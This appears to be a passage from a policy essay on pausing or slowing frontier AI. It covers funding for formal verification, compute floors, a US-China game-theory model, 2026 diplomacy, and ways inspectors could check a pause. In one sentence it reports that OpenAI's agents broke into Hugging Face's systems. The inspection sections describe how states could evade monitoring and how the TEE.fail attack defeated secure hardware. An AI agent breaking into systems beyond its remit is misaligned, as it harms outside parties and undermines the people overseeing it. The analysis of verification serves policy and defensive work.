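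In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF again asks for less than half of what Congress last provided. A House committee approved $7 billion (AERA, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*, 2026), while the Senate's draft contains a modest increase. The deadline for a decision is 11 December, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026).

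Philanthropists have mostly supported proof tools for mathematics, some of which also help with software. Renaissance Philanthropy's AI for Math Fund awarded $18 million in 2025.

| Funder and purpose | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA: Safeguarded AI | £59m (about $79m) | Whole programme, from 2024 | Ammann |
| Part of that programme: AI-enabled formal methods in cybersecurity | £20m (about $27m) | Applications closed July 2026 | *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* |
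| DARPA: PROVERS and TRACTOR | – | Current | HigherGov |
| DARPA: Capstone and Accelerator | – | Projects of 18 to 24 months | MeriTalk, DARPA |
| NSF: all fields, enacted | $8.75bn | Fiscal 2026 | Congressional Research Service |
| NSF: all fields, requested | $3.9bn | Fiscal 2026 | Congressional Research Service |
| NSF: all fields, requested, excluding a one-off $900m for a ship | $3.96bn | Fiscal 2027 | NSF |
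| NSF: all fields, House committee's bill | $7bn | Fiscal 2027 | AERA |
| NSF: AI research, requested | $655m | Fiscal 2027 | NSF |
| NSF: cybersecurity scholarships, requested | $21.7m | Fiscal 2027 | NSF |
| AI for Math Fund | $18m | 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy |

Most of NSF's money goes to subjects unrelated to proofs. At a guess, NSF spends $50 million a year on formal methods and DARPA spends $100 million. Adding the money for ARIA's whole programme and the maths fund, as if it were all spent in a single year, brings the total to about $250 million.

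In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect roughly $500 billion of capital spending that year, much of it on data centres for AI. At that rate, they would spend $250 million in less than four and a half hours. OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. Even if the guesses for DARPA and NSF are several times too low, public funding for proofs is tiny compared with what companies spend on frontier AI.

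### Whether a pause would free money

Investors and lenders provide those billions because they expect stronger models to bring in revenue. If a pause removed that prospect, many would put their money elsewhere, and a company that still had to pay for its data centres would look for income before it funded free software. In its 2026 filing to investors, which Gan cites, Anthropic warns that it may hold infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change.

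Companies' voluntary promises are not a reliable alternative. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team responsible had never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same year.

Governments could instead charge a levy on capital spending. A rate of 0.1% on $500 billion would raise $500 million, twice the estimated total cost of the proofs. Governments could charge it without a pause, and a pause would probably reduce the revenue because companies would build fewer data centres.

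### People who can write specifications

Specialists are harder to find than money. A 2006 estimate put the number of formal-methods experts below 5,000. If it has grown by 5% a year since then, there are now at most about 13,000. Far fewer have proved anything about a kernel, compiler or hypervisor. A rough guess is 500, or fifty teams of ten, which fits how often the same people turn up. Kathleen Fisher, for example, started HACMS, later announced the Accelerator while heading a DARPA office, and now runs ARIA.

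Some AI researchers would be useful immediately. People who build coding agents could improve the ones that write proofs, and those who train models could use the proof checker to grade every attempt automatically. But specifying a hypervisor and reasoning about memory that several processor cores share require different skills, which operating-system engineers would probably learn faster than AI researchers.

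Suppose 1,000 AI researchers switched to this research at the start of a 12-month pause and needed nine months of training. They would contribute 250 person-years before the pause ended, compared with 500 from the existing specialists, who would also lose time teaching them. A pause would not oblige anyone to switch, and companies would still need many of their researchers to improve products and make existing models cheaper to run.

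### Compute floors

Compute is easier to redirect, because chips that stop training a model can run proof-writing agents instead. Lifland and colleagues propose compute floors, which are minimum shares of a company's compute reserved for particular uses. In their example, 70% serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. For comparison, Larsen and Dean illustrate their own proposal with a company that devotes 64% of its compute to capability research and 4% to other research.

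Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish their results because regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. If a company used the reserved compute to improve its models, it would pay the full cost and then have to share the results with its competitors. Auditors could let it withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. The minimum share of compute reserved for safety research would start at about 5% and rise to 25% only if the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress.

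Proofs about infrastructure suit this rule well, because outsiders can check a proof only if it is published, and publishing a verified kernel reveals little about the company's AI models. The rule would need an exception for failed proofs that expose a flaw, at least until maintainers had fixed the flaw. The regulator would also have to state that work on kernels counts as safety research, since Lifland and colleagues define safety research as studying and managing the risks of the systems a company is building.

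At present, verification could use only a small part of that 25%. Suppose a frontier company spends $10 billion a year on compute, and the compute for the xv6 proof cost $30,000, over ten times what Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid for subscriptions. A quarter of the company's spending would cover more than 80,000 projects of xv6's size. But each would also need about 0.6 person-years of expert work, so 500 specialists could finish only about 830 a year. These would use $25 million of compute, or 1% of the amount set aside.

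Verifying larger programs takes more experts as well as more compute. Under the square law, verifying KVM would take about $15 million of compute and 280 person-years. Verification could use far more of the floor if agents learned to choose abstractions and draft specifications by themselves. Until then, nearly all of the floor would go to alignment and other safety research.

Somebody also has to give up compute for the safety research. Gan compares taking it from customers, who would lose services now, with taking it from capability research, which would make customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research would eventually free up. In Gan's basic scenario, taking it from capability research causes the smaller loss once that research uses more than 64% of compute. According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went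 to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, slowing capability research is the less harmful way to supply compute for safety, which is a point in favour of pacing.

### Funding the work without a pause

Employing 500 specialists at $250,000 each would cost $125 million a year, and their agents would need about $25 million of compute. Governments could afford that now, without stopping anyone's research.

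In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) made 23 recommendations that would not require a pause. It looked for measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks of automated AI research prove small. One recommendation is that American security agencies invest more in cyber resilience. IFP's examples include the Great Refactor, more secure hypervisors at cloud companies, and Operation Patchlight, a three-year effort to find and patch flaws in open-source code. Another would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. IFP argues that better defences could raise the level of danger at which pacing becomes necessary.

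Little of this money is for proofs. The "verification" programmes that IFP wants from DARPA and NSF would research ways to check compliance by confirming how companies and countries use their AI chips. Its cybersecurity proposals rely mainly on patching, rewriting and monitoring, although a project to secure hypervisors could include proofs. But agencies could fund proofs without waiting for new laws. Kraprayoon suggests moving 5% to 10% of existing federal AI research funds to security and reliability, which would be $33 million to $66 million a year from NSF's requested AI budget alone.

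Funding the work early would also make a later pause more productive. NSF typically takes about six months to decide on a grant application, and new researchers then need training. If a 12-month pause began before agencies had awarded any money, it could be half over when the first projects started.

The obstacle is political. The administration's 2027 budget would cut $707 million from CISA, the agency that helps protect America's critical infrastructure. MeriTalk reports that CISA already has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. A government alarmed enough to impose a pause might spend more on defence, but it could also do that without a pause.

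### Competing with the AI race for people

Supporters of a pause can reply that research money buys less while AI companies are racing, because those companies compete for the same people. A salary of $250,000 is low in this market. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. AI companies also value the people who are best at using AI to produce proofs, such as Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Governments want such people too, since someone who can prove a hypervisor secure also knows where to attack one.

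Racing also takes up managers' attention. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each company might prefer that everyone slow down but fears falling behind if it slows alone. Similarly, a company that moved 100 of its best engineers to shared infrastructure would lose their work on other projects, while its rivals could use the results without contributing. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, OpenAI did pause its own training. Altman later said that companies might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden".

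A levy on every company, or a rule that each must devote at least 5% of its compute to the research, would remove the disadvantage of acting alone while development continued. A pause would go further by making capability researchers less valuable to their employers, but only for as long as people expected it to last. Few researchers would retrain during a six-month pause if they could return to their old jobs afterwards. A pause of several years would persuade many more to move, but it would also do the most damage to the investment that funds their salaries.

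## Rivalry between states and checking that a pause holds

Few researchers will change jobs for a pause that they expect to collapse, and the usual reason for expecting this is competition with China. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies carried on, the United States would lose its lead. China's leaders likewise fear stopping while American companies carry on. Whether these fears rule out a pause depends on what each government could gain by breaking one, and on whether the other would notice.

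### The race as a two-state game

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between pausing frontier AI and racing ahead. A state that races alone gains *g* from its lead, through wealth and military power. A state that pauses alone loses *v*, because its rival can use that lead against it. Racing also endangers both states, since an AI that escapes human control could harm both. Each state's loss from this danger is *d*₁ if only one of them races and *d*₂ if both do. If both pause, each gets zero.

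The table shows what happens with the invented values *g* = 4, *v* = 6, *d*₁ = 3 and *d*₂ = 5.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −9, B: 1 |
| A races | A: 1, B: −9 | A: −5, B: −5 |

If B pauses, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B races, A gets −5 by racing and −9 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with −5 each, although both would prefer the zero they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

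*g* > *d*₁  and  *v* > *d*₂ − *d*₁.

For a state, the benefit of a lead outweighs the danger of getting it, and the harm of falling behind outweighs the danger the state adds by joining the race.

Now suppose both governments come to believe that even a single racer would probably lose control of its AI, so that *d*₁ rises to 5 and *d*₂ to 7. Racing alone is now worth −1, which is worse than a joint pause. But if B races, A still prefers racing (−7) to pausing (−11). Each state wants to pause if the other does, so it only needs to be confident that the other will. John Strand, who owns a security company, argued in a TechRadar feature also called *Pacing the Frontier* that slowing down works only for a state that believes its rival will slow down too.

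Much of the argument about China is about the size of *g* and *v*. Amodei has written that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination and why it should matter more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. If Bauschard is right, both numbers are smaller than US policymakers assume, and a joint pause is easier to sustain. He still agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

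### How secure infrastructure changes the payoffs

A lead in AI is partly a lead in cyberattack. Suppose that cyberattack accounts for half of *g* and half of *v*, and that both states install systems that resist it. Then *g* falls to 2 and *v* to 3. With the original dangers of 3 and 5, the table becomes:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −6, B: −1 |
| A races | A: −1, B: −6 | A: −5, B: −5 |

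A's best choice now depends on whether B races. If *r* is the probability that B is secretly racing, A's expected payoff is −6*r* from pausing and −5*r* − (1 − *r*) from racing, so pausing is better when *r* is below one half. If secure systems removed three-quarters of *v* instead of half, A would get −4.5 by pausing while B raced, which is better than the −5 it would get by racing too.

Stronger defences in B reduce A's temptation to break a joint pause. If A protects only its own systems, it has less to fear from a racing rival, but it could still use a lead to break into B's computers, so its *g* is still 4 and it would still gain by breaking the pause. A government that wanted a stable pause would therefore have a reason to share its verified kernels with its rival, which it could easily do by publishing the code.

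This result might not hold, because cyberattack may be a small part of what a lead is worth (*g*) compared with economic growth and new weapons. With these numbers, the result holds only if cyberattack makes up more than a quarter of *g*. If *g* were 10, it would have to make up more than 70%.

Secure infrastructure might also make racing safer. If it halved *d*₁ and *d*₂ as well, every number in the original table would halve, and racing would again be best for both. Proofs strengthen the case for a pause only if they reduce the stakes of the rivalry by more than they reduce the shared danger. That seems likely, because a misaligned AI may not need a software flaw to cause a catastrophe, while a state attacking a power grid often needs one, but it is a judgement. The effect would also arrive slowly, since owners take years to replace old equipment.

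### The value of insecure software to intelligence services

Governments also break into computers, and they need flaws to do it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years before it told Microsoft. In April 2017, a group of hackers published EternalBlue, the agency's tool for exploiting it. A month later, North Korean attackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England.

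China has a similar interest. Since 2021, it has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry passes the reports to organizations that work with China's main civilian intelligence agency.

A government that gave its rival a verified kernel would lose some of its access to the rival's systems. In the first table, moving from a race to a stable joint pause is worth 5 to each state, so the exchange makes sense if the lost intelligence is worth less than that. However, the agency that loses the access gets little of the benefit, and it advises the government on the decision. The NSA also protects American systems and paid for the development of Cryptol, Galois's language for specifying cryptography, so it has reasons both to support the exchange and to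 oppose it.

A rival state might refuse secure software offered as a gift because it suspects the software is rigged. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 governments. A proof that the software is secure is a good answer to this suspicion because the recipient can check it with its own software, though the chips could still be rigged.

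Spying is also one way to find out whether a rival is keeping to a pause. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop methods of monitoring foreign AI compute without the other country's cooperation. Some of those methods would stop working if China's data centres ran verified software. Secure infrastructure would reduce the harm from an undetected breach of the pause, but it would also make breaches harder to detect, so the states would need to agree on checks.

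### How large the American lead is

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months, and estimate that a rival would take about a year to catch up with a leader that paused. While the leader is advancing, a follower can imitate its methods and train on its models' answers. Once the leader pauses, the follower has to do its own research, so catching up takes longer than the lead. The two estimates imply that the follower would cover the remaining ground at one-third to two-thirds of the leader's earlier speed.

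The difference in compute helps explain why it would be slower. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, so it is weak evidence of either country's total. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, although AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in mid-November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. In an essay on how the rivalry might look by 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and argues that America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage.

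On these estimates, the United States could pause alone for about a year before China caught up. That is long enough to verify several small kernels and install some of them in cloud servers, but far too short to replace the equipment in power stations. Slowing down would use up less of the lead than stopping. If a follower can manage only half the leader's current speed on its own, the leader could halve its speed for years without falling behind.

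A lead also makes a joint pause less attractive to the state that is behind. In the tables, both states get zero if they pause, but a freeze at today's level would leave China with weaker models and fewer chips. If that lowered China's payoff from a joint pause to −2, China would do better by racing alone (−1), even in the table with secure infrastructure. China would probably want something in return, and the obvious candidates are chips or access to American models, which many in Washington least want to give.

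### What Amodei, the two governments and treaty advocates want

Amodei's position has changed over the year. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that if democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would continue. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, given AI's military value and the lack of any way to enforce a halt. He wanted to slow them down by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, which would let democracies build a little more carefully.

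By September, Amodei was proposing that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He wanted to slow American companies only as far as their lead allowed, and thought a full pause was unlikely soon. In November, he said authoritarian states must not be the first to build AI, and that the United States should keep its export controls while it negotiates.

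Export controls lengthen the lead over China and so allow more time for pacing, which is why IFP supports them. But they also give China less reason to believe that pacing is about safety.

In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to "keep it that way". Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused those calling for one of fearmongering, and Beijing described the calls as part of a "Cold War playbook". Some suspicion of the AI companies is reasonable. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, accepts that their leaders are worried but warns readers not to overlook their financial and political interests.

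China supports international rules on AI in general, but nothing described here commits it to slowing down. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss globally applicable standards and keep AI under human control. The foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has also promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in July, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部介绍2026世界人工智能大会成果和亮点* (2026).

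Advocates of a treaty want much more than either government does. Some would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about one-twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, and put every cluster of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored site. They would keep the ban until people knew how to build superintelligence safely. They accept that this means giving up useful AI and the American lead, that secrets might leak through inspections, and that governments could abuse the powers involved, but they think racing to superintelligence is worse. A treaty like this would leave plenty of time to verify infrastructure, but its low thresholds would require inspectors to track clusters that cost perhaps half a million dollars each.

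Others prefer to start a pause with friendly countries. The Toda Peace Institute objects that a coalition of democracies would have trouble checking compliance and would lack legitimacy, because an engineered virus or an uncontrolled AI could harm members and non-members. A coalition could still slow most of the leading companies, since nearly all are American, but only for as long as their lead lasts.

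### What the US-China talks had produced by December 2026

Talks between the US and Chinese governments have moved quickly since September but have not covered the speed of AI development. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that both sides left chip export controls out of the discussion. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, that round of trade talks included a first dialogue on AI.

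At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Wu found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

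In a speech on 10 November, excerpted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could help a later agreement, since governments that test models the same way can more easily agree on a threshold. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. A week later, neither government had said who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

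When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. At the same meeting, Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). By the end of the month, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

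The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. So far they have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved in major military operations. Neither has agreed to limit AI development or to let the other inspect a data centre. IFP suggests using the dialogue to prepare joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and ways to check that they are followed. This would be a modest next step, as it would not require anyone to slow down yet.

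### How inspectors could check a pause

Fortune (2026) reports that some experts want an agreement modelled on nuclear arms control, with limits on each side and ways to confirm that both keep them. How good the checks must be depends on the temptation to cheat. In the first table, a state that breaks a joint pause gets 1 if nobody notices. If its rival notices in time and starts racing too, both get −5. With a probability *p* of detection, cheating has an expected value of

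(1 − *p*) × 1 − 5*p* = 1 − 6*p*,

which is negative once *p* exceeds one-sixth. If *g* were 10 instead of 4, *p* would have to exceed 58%. A government would probably insist on better odds than these, because an undetected breach costs the honest state 9.

Most proposals for compliance checking concentrate on chips, which are easier to count than ideas. The table shows the main methods.

| Method | What inspectors do | How a state could evade it |
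|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Record chips as they leave the factory and confirm where they are | Smuggle chips, or build an undeclared factory |
| Monitored data centres | Watch power use, cooling and network cables, and visit the site | Spread the work over many small sites |
| Secure enclosures | Seal chips in cases that record their work and detect tampering | Defeat the sensors, or alter the device before installation |
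| Re-running declared workloads | Repeat random samples of the recorded work on trusted chips | Use chips that it never declared |
| Limits on research | Interview staff, audit projects and protect whistleblowers | Move a small team to a secret site |

Chip accounting is promising because so few companies can make advanced chips, but many chips are already in circulation. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s, in one place and running at 40% of peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, about five times GPT-4's estimated total, in three weeks. They would also draw about 200 megawatts, as much as 160,000 American homes, which would be hard to hide from satellites or the electricity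 grid. A cheat willing to take six months could do the same training with 16,000 chips and about 22 megawatts, no more than an ordinary factory might use.

Timing a signal can show roughly where a chip is. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if an inspector sends a chip a message and gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the inspector, since the signal travels both ways. The chip has to sign its answer with a secret key so that another machine nearby can't answer for it.

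Re-running workloads checks what declared chips were doing. The operator divides the work into short segments, stores the state of the computation at the start and end of each, and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the records so that nobody can change them later. Inspectors then choose segments at random and repeat them. If a share *f* of the segments is false, the chance that *n* checks all miss them is

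(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the segments were false, 300 random checks would miss all of the false ones about 5% of the time. A large data centre might record millions of segments, so inspectors would need to repeat only a tiny part of the work.

Research is the hardest thing to limit. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. AI research needs fewer people, and its results fit on a memory card. Yet a pause that did not limit research would weaken over time. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. After two years, the cheat with 16,000 chips could get the same capability from about 1,800, drawing 2.5 megawatts.

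### The circularity of trusted checking

A device that records what chips do has to sit in a data centre in the host state, and both governments need to trust it. The inspecting state must be sure that the host has not altered the device, and the host must be sure that it does not leak model weights or military secrets. A device that satisfied both would need a processor and software that follow their specification, proven isolation between the secrets it reads and the report it sends, secure cryptography, and a case that detects tampering.

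This is provable infrastructure on a small scale. Supporters want a pause to give researchers time to build such systems, but some of those systems may have to exist before a pause can begin.

Today's secure hardware is not good enough to check that a pause holds. Processors from Intel and AMD have protected areas that are supposed to keep data secret even from the machine's owner, and Nvidia's AI chips have a similar feature. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between processor and memory. They extracted the keys that the Intel and AMD processors use to prove they are genuine, and used those keys to undermine Nvidia's protection too. Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim that their products resist physical attacks, but hardware used to verify an arms-control agreement has to resist such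 attacks by the owner of the building.

China mistrusts American technology too. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. China would be just as suspicious of a monitoring device that only American companies could make.

Proofs solve the software part of this problem unusually well. Each government can check a proof with a checker it wrote itself, so it doesn't matter which country wrote the code. The code can also be small, and work on it and its specification can start without a pause. At xv6's rate, 10,000 lines would take less than one person-year, plus the time both governments' experts would need to argue about the specification.

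The chip is the harder part, because a proof covers its design, but somebody could change the chip itself during manufacture. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to sabotage a circuit by altering only the electrical properties of a few transistors. The wiring stays the same, so the usual inspection under a microscope would not reveal the change.

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty, since they need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alex Glaser built a prototype detector around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. Chips made decades ago are unlikely to contain a back door aimed at warhead inspections, and the 6502 is simple enough for both sides to examine. An old processor could not monitor a modern data centre's traffic directly, but it might check the signatures on a log or compare fingerprints,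 so the part both sides have to trust could be slow and simple.

### Starting with cruder checks

Some checks avoid the circularity because they need no trusted computer. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and relied on satellites to check compliance. They did not accept extensive inspections on each other's territory until 1987. Satellites and power meters can likewise find large data centres without revealing anything about the models inside.

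Switched-off chips are the easiest to check, since inspectors need only seals, cameras and a power meter. A complete shutdown would therefore be easier to monitor than the pause most proposals intend, in which existing models stay in use. During such a pause, inspectors would have to tell whether chips are answering customers' questions or training a stronger model.

Network cables offer a rough way to tell training from serving customers. Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group of chips can serve customers by itself. Inspectors could split a data centre into small groups of chips, leave only a slow connection between them, and check by eye that nobody had added cables. But people are learning to train over slow connections. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on computers spread over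 three continents, though that model was far from the frontier. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and learns from the best, makes training even harder to distinguish, because much of the work looks like serving customers.

Prototypes of the more advanced checks cover only parts of the problem. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that estimates where its chips are. Adam Karvonen and colleagues showed the same year that inspectors can check a language model's answers even though chips do not round numbers identically every time. Using the same random choices as the operator, they could almost always detect a heavily compressed substitute within 300 tokens (words or parts of words). This helps confirm that declared chips are serving the declared model, but it does not detect undeclared chips.

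Secure enclosures are less advanced. In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues, including ARIA's Nora Ammann, set out a design that would put each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor to enforce rules the parties have agreed on. Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed the field the same year and identified six largely independent ways to check an agreement, three based on chips or attached devices and three on people, such as whistleblowers. They thought states could eventually rely on a combination, but warned that some of the technology did not exist yet and that nobody had tested other parts under attack.

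Only a small group of engineers is working on this, according to Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026). IFP proposes expanding the effort through a consortium of government and industry, with shared hardware for testing, prizes for breaking or improving the devices, and a fully verifiable data centre as a demonstration. Inviting Chinese engineers to attack the devices would also be worthwhile, since an American demonstration cannot show that China would trust the result.

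Cruder checks might be enough for a pause of about a year. They would probably reveal a site drawing 200 megawatts, and secure infrastructure would reduce what a smaller violation could achieve. The checks would not stop a determined state from hiding 16,000 chips, and it would need fewer hidden chips as AI methods improved. Neither government is likely to open its military data centres at first, which leaves another gap. A longer pause would need better monitoring devices within a year or two, so researchers would have to work on those before securing hospitals and power stations.
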